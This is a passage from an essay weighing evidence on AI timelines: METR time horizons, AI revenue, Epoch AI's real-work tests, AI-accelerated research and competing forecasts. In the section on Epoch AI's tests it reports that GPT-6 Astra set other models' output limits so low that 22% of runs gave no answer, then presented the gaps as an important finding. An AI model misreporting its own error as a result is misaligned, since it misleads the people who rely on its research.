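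Matthews has better evidence in the forecasts for 2025 that Cotra and the forecaster Peter Wildeford made at the end of 2024. These had dates and numbers, and he found them very accurate, except that both forecasters greatly underestimated how much AI companies would earn. By contrast, Piper (2025), in *Looking back at a year of AI cope and progress*, found that people who forecast 2025 from their feelings about AI did badly, because those who disliked it assumed it must also be useless.

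In *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, Schubert (2026) says he has some "conservative instincts", meaning that he prefers plain evidence to long chains of reasoning. Ten years ago that preference favoured late dates for general AI, because the case for early ones rested on theory. Now researchers can measure the length of the tasks AI completes, and customers' spending on AI is growing rapidly. Someone who expects a very long wait has to assume that these trends will slow dramatically, so Schubert thinks the burden of proof is on them.

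Yarrow Bouchard replied under the post that a trend without a causal explanation shows very little. A driver pressing the accelerator could extrapolate to a speed faster than light, and The Economist once jokingly extrapolated to a razor with 14 blades. Bouchard quoted Deutsch's remark that anyone offered such a forecast is "being told a wizard did it". Allen and Greaves had made the same objection to Kurzweil in 2011.

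Bouchard is right that causes matter. The compute used in the largest training runs had grown tenfold a year for five years when Brockman predicted five more, and the growth stopped almost at once. Carey had asked who would pay for it and seen that it couldn't last. But a forecast that a trend will stop also needs a cause. The known causes of recent progress include more spending by companies, better chips and methods that get more out of each calculation. A sceptic should say which of these will fail and roughly when. Which side has the burden of proof affects only who has to argue first, not what probability a forecaster should give.

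Bouchard's *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, from April 2025, makes a forecast that others can grade and gives more than a dozen reasons for it. The deadline is still three years away, but some of the reasons failed within 20 months, including the claims that scores on ARC-AGI-2 were flat and that progress on driverless cars was "dismal". Other reasons have held, as large expert panels still give dates around 2050 for AGI and AI has had little clear effect on national productivity. The premises about what machines could do went out of date much faster than those about the economy.

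### Do measured trends carry over to messy work?

In 2015 Brooks warned that people see a machine perform well on one task and assume a competence it doesn't have. Critics of METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of AI progress, make much the same objection.

To calculate a time horizon, METR's researchers assemble tasks, mostly in software, that range from very short to many hours long. They record how long skilled people take over each one, then give the tasks to an AI model and fit a curve to its results:

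P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which that chance is one half. If β is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter of that length.

In episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026), METR's David Rein explains that Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes means it completes about half the tasks that take a person that long. The figure doesn't measure how long the model itself works, and the model fails at some shorter tasks.

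METR first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons* reports that an update in early 2026 shortened the doubling time to about three and a half months for recent models, or roughly tenfold growth a year. A working month of 167 hours is about 35 times Opus 4.5's horizon, so reaching it would take just over five doublings. Measured from that model's release in November 2025, those doublings would bring AI to month-long tasks around May 2027 at the faster rate and around November 2028 at the slower one.

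The faster rate may not last. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that it reflects a one-time expansion of reinforcement learning, which would bring the longer trend forward by less than a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* offers some support. It found a speed-up on three of four measures, and the exception, WeirdML V2, uses a sort of task on which developers had not concentrated their reinforcement learning. That test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Cost is another concern. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, notes that models completed longer tasks partly by using much more computation, and that some agents cost about as much per hour as a human engineer.

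It is harder to tell what a long horizon means for ordinary jobs, because METR's tasks are unusually well defined, as Schubert concedes and some of METR's own researchers acknowledge. Bouchard cites stronger criticism from Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, who call it "misguided" to use the graph to predict what future AI will do, and from Nathan Witkin of New York University, who thinks the graph has so many errors that readers should learn nothing from it. Another commenter answered that other groups had found doubling times of about four months on very different tasks. Bouchard objected that one of these groups had copied METR's method and that another had put everything the model needed into the prompt, which rarely happens at work.

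Witkin's verdict looks too strong, because similar results on different tasks with different human testers are unlikely to be a coincidence. But the studies may share the weakness that matters most here, which is that they are good evidence of progress on tasks somebody has already specified and much weaker evidence about work in which a large part of the job is finding out what to do.

Revenue avoids this problem, since customers bring their own messy tasks and stop paying if the results are useless. JoshYou, a commenter on Schubert's post, gave the figures. OpenAI's revenue grew by 200–300% in 2025 and Anthropic's by about 800%. Anthropic's then tripled in one quarter of 2026, and by early May it was reportedly approaching $45 billion a year. The growth rate of fast-growing software companies usually falls by a third to a half each time their revenue doubles.

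Sales like these make it hard to argue that AI is only good at tests. But Bouchard pointed out that they don't measure generality, because a tool that only wrote software could earn an enormous amount. JoshYou agreed that the figures don't prove transformative AI is imminent and thought it would be stupid to project the quarterly rate even to the end of the year.

Epoch AI has tested models directly on messy work. It gives them tasks its staff regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and marks the results against the standard it sets for employees. A score of 100% would mean the task was fine to automate. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two best models averaged 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found in November that none of six models met the staff standard on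 any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. This is good evidence for Brooks's point, because the benchmarks missed a large difference in how well the models did real work.

The failures were often errors of judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit for other models so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. In November, models tended to rely on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work.

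The headline result slightly understates what the models can do, though. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If testers drop each task that models learn to do, models will always fail the tasks that are left. The test also covers one small research group with high standards. On the Remote Labor Index, where the standard is what a reasonable client would accept, Fable 5.2 succeeded at 41.3% of projects.

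Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls the same model "almost" AGI, which he defines as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He acknowledges that this definition leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many, so his judgement is compatible with Epoch AI's result.

The dispute should become easier to settle once models' time horizons reach a working month. If models by then meet the staff standard on most of a fixed list of Epoch AI's tasks, the measured trends will have carried over to office work. But if an employee still has to find and correct their mistakes, Brooks's distinction will have held for another decade.

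### Is AI speeding up AI research?

In the modern form of Allen and Greaves's "complexity brake", researchers find the easy improvements first, so each later one takes more work. Wiblin pointed out in January 2026 that AI could therefore write 95% of a company's code and only keep research at its old pace. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI takes over AI research, left this effect out of its first model. Including it moved the scenario's dates one to two years later.

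Kurzweil expected better tools to overcome such brakes. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that it had seen no significant speed-up of this kind, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed one model's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment. On 29 November, however, The News International published an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, though he gave fewer figures than the October report.

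The evidence from Anthropic points the other way. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before (summarised in Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026), and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. Their estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on the analysis, and the figure fell to 1.4-fold when they included other companies' models. Most of the evidence concerned tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

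Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much help a doubling would require. Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. Suppose that each normally contributes half and that compute keeps growing at its old rate. Methods must then improve three times as fast for the total to double, since (1 + 3)/2 = 2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour, L, and compute for experiments, C. In a simple economic model that treats the two as equally important,

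rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(L × C)

If C stays the same, tripling the rate takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range at this step is four to nine, rising to about ten with an allowance for improvements getting harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

Such reports deserve caution. In an experiment METR published in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a great deal since, but people may not have become better at judging their own speed. Cotra's figure of ten also depends on the assumption that AI caused the doubling.

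The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a page begun in 2024), doubts that AI assistance caused the speed-up in Anthropic's progress. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Nobody credited coding agents then, because they weren't good enough. Anthropic's pace doubled in late 2025, so it may have had the same one-off gain a year later. The leading models also aren't improving at about four times the original rate, as they should be by now if AI assistance had caused a further speed-up.

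OpenAI's figures are for pretraining, the first stage of training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each word-fragment that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right fragment a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4, the same uncertainty as choosing among four equally likely options.

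OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on code from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates from these results that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, worried that the shape of the graph was an artefact of measurement. The post describes this as unlikely but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

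Even if the sudden improvement is real, AI need not have caused it. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary human research at once. Brockman had described a model of about March 2026 in similar terms, which fits the date of the sudden improvement. Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability, since it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 while the models improved enormously. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of ability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own curve on 4 December and explained that loss leaves out everything models gain from reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight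 models improve 52%*, estimated that the ability of openly available models grows about half as fast as usual even when loss stays the same.

The assessment at Anthropic is therefore the stronger evidence that AI is speeding up research, and the loss figures add little to it. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that progress sped up even though training compute grew no faster, which counts against the view that extra labour hardly helps without extra compute. But a shortage of compute could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, and Davidson thinks the question "could still go either way".

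If Anthropic's progress sped up because of a one-off gain from reinforcement learning, it should stay at the new pace or slow down. If it sped up because AI is accelerating AI research, it should speed up again during 2027 without a matching rise in compute. The second explanation would be much more convincing if Google DeepMind showed the same pattern.

### Does the current method need a new idea?

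Deutsch thought the field lacked one great idea, Winfield listed several missing pieces, and Brooks compared existing methods to aircraft that could never reach the Moon. Today, sceptics most often say the missing piece is continual learning, the ability to keep improving with experience after training ends. This objection combines two of Marcus's ten concerns, the need for huge amounts of data and the assumption of a stable world. Wiblin notes that an AI system in a new job soon stops improving.

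Readers of Astral Codex Ten debated a strong form of the argument, which they attributed to the researcher Steven Byrnes. In this view, a language model begins by imitating text, and no later training can make it a continual learner, because a continual learner has to learn continually from the start. Some readers added that models are bad at "hyperpolation" (extending a pattern in a direction the examples never covered) and that original research depends on it. Another replied that people find hyperpolation hard too.

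Filling the gap with reinforcement learning may take a lot of computation. A model can write hundreds of pages of reasoning and learn from them only whether its final answer was right. According to Wiblin, Ord estimates that a model learns perhaps a millionth as much per calculation this way as it does from predicting text. Companies could expand reinforcement learning quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, but nobody has enough chips to expand it another thousandfold.

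The sceptics' opponents answer that companies haven't had much reason to look for alternatives to scaling, and that if scaling stalls, they will put all their researchers and money into finding a new method. One reader thought continual learning was mainly a commercial question, since a developer that replaces its model every few months gains little from a model that learns slowly on the job. Wiblin says developers have already hit diminishing returns several times, and moved from predicting text to training on human feedback, and then to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. He doesn't claim to know whether they will find another method.

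One reader's claim that current models cannot learn on the fly is too strong. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games without any change to its weights, and in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calls it a step change in how efficiently a model learns such rules. But a game is short compared with a job, so this doesn't show that a model can keep learning over the length of a job.

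Even if the sceptics are right that a new idea is necessary, finding it may not take decades. Researchers published the network design behind language models in 2017, and large-scale training in reasoning followed in 2024. At that rate, one missing idea would delay general AI by years rather than decades. This estimate is probably too optimistic because it counts only the ideas that people did find, but nobody has shown that continual learning requires one of Deutsch's "best ideas ever".

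A company could test this by putting a model in an ordinary job for six months, without its developer retraining it, and comparing its improvement with a new employee's. If the two improve equally, it doesn't matter whether the model learned by changing its weights or by keeping good notes. The sceptics' case would be much stronger if training budgets kept growing for several years and models still stopped improving after their first week on the job.

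### How soon?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to say that models were becoming impressive as fast as optimists predicted but useful only as fast as sceptics predicted. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. On 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he said he had changed his mind. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

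A major reason was the speed of progress in mathematics. That progress is a sensible reason to expect faster AI research, because a program can score much of that research automatically, as it can check a proof. It is a weaker reason to expect AI to match the best lawyer or manager by 2030. In 2025, as Wiblin recalls, many people in the industry hoped that training on mathematics and code would also improve AI's performance on messier tasks, but it mostly didn't. People who once expected a champion chess program to be generally intelligent made a similar inference, though mathematics is a far broader skill than chess.

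The researcher Ege Erdil still expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. His forecast differs from Patel's partly because they chose different events. AI could surpass every expert in 2030 and still need ten years to take over everyone's work, so both dates could be right. They disagree more clearly about the next two years, because Patel expects AI to match the best researchers in that time.

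Forecasts have also been unstable. Wiblin reports that Metaculus's median date for strong AGI moved from July 2031 to November 2033 during 2025, when reasoning models disappointed people. By October 2026 it had moved to November 2030. Some of these changes were reasonable responses to news, but a median that shifts this much in under two years is a poor basis for a confident plan.

The median may also hide how the forecast's probability is spread over time. Wiblin thinks 2028 to 2032 will be a decisive period. Until 2032, AI companies can grow quickly by taking chips, electricity and staff from other industries, but by then they will already be using much of what exists. If AGI hasn't arrived by that point, progress will depend on building new chip factories and could slow down. Someone who accepts this should put more probability on the next six years than on the six after that, and still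 leave a good deal for much later dates.

By the end of 2028 it should be clear whether AI can choose and run research as well as the best people at a leading company. If it can't, Patel's nearer forecast will have failed, and Erdil's slower forecast will look more likely. Either way, 2028 will be too early to judge Erdil's median estimate. The start of 2030 is a better date for comparing the two sides, because Bouchard's forecast falls due then and Patel's will be close to due.

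### The same questions for optimists

The record of the 2010s also suggests that a useful optimistic claim has a date and a mechanism, and makes clear whether it is about what AI can do or how widely people use it.

| Claim | Date | Mechanism | About |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman: OpenAI has reached AGI | September 2026 | None needed, but no definition either | Ability |
| Pachocki: a burst of advances in pretraining | "As soon as 2027" | AI helps to discover better training methods | Ability |
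| Cotra: naive extrapolation to superintelligence | Within a year, so by November 2027 | Better AI speeds up research, which improves AI | Ability |
| Patel: the best experts in every field | 2030 | Progress in mathematics carries over | Ability |
| Schubert: AI a large share of the economy | Within about ten years | Revenue keeps growing | Deployment |

Pachocki wrote that the advances could conceivably come as soon as 2027, so he won't have been wrong if they don't come that year or the next. He would need to add a latest date or a probability to make the forecast testable.

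Cotra's claim is much easier to test because it has a date and each step of the reasoning is open to criticism. Cotra also calls the extrapolation naive, so it would be unfair to grade it later as a confident forecast. But the extrapolation depends on each gain in ability continuing to produce a large enough gain in research, which Davidson considers unsettled.

A company's own report that it has met a target needs an outside check. In October 2025 OpenAI said it aimed to have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. Latent Space reports that when Astra came out, on schedule, Pachocki said the intern-level assistant had arrived. Interns' abilities vary widely, and OpenAI had set no public test for the target. Epoch AI's staff, who have a written standard, found that Astra's research plans were promising but that it struggled to turn them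 into workable experiments.

Optimists most often go wrong by assuming that AI will be widely used as soon as it is capable enough. The economists in a Forecasting Research Institute survey considered a scenario in which, by 2030, AI outperforms top people at research, coding and leadership and handles nearly all physical tasks. They still projected economic growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050, with 55% of adults in the labour force compared with about 61% now. Schubert suspects they hadn't fully absorbed the scenario, and that seems likely, since employers would have little reason to keep so many people. But the economists know how slowly businesses reorganise, and an optimist who rejects their projections needs to explain why AI would spread faster than electric motors did.

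Investment and revenue have been the exception, exceeding these forecasts. Matthews notes that Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 report *Situational Awareness* struck many readers as extreme, projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, and actual spending is well above that. Cotra and Wildeford underestimated what AI companies would earn in 2025. Companies can buy chips and sell subscriptions without a hospital or law firm changing how it works, so investment and revenue can grow much faster than the uses of AI that require such changes.
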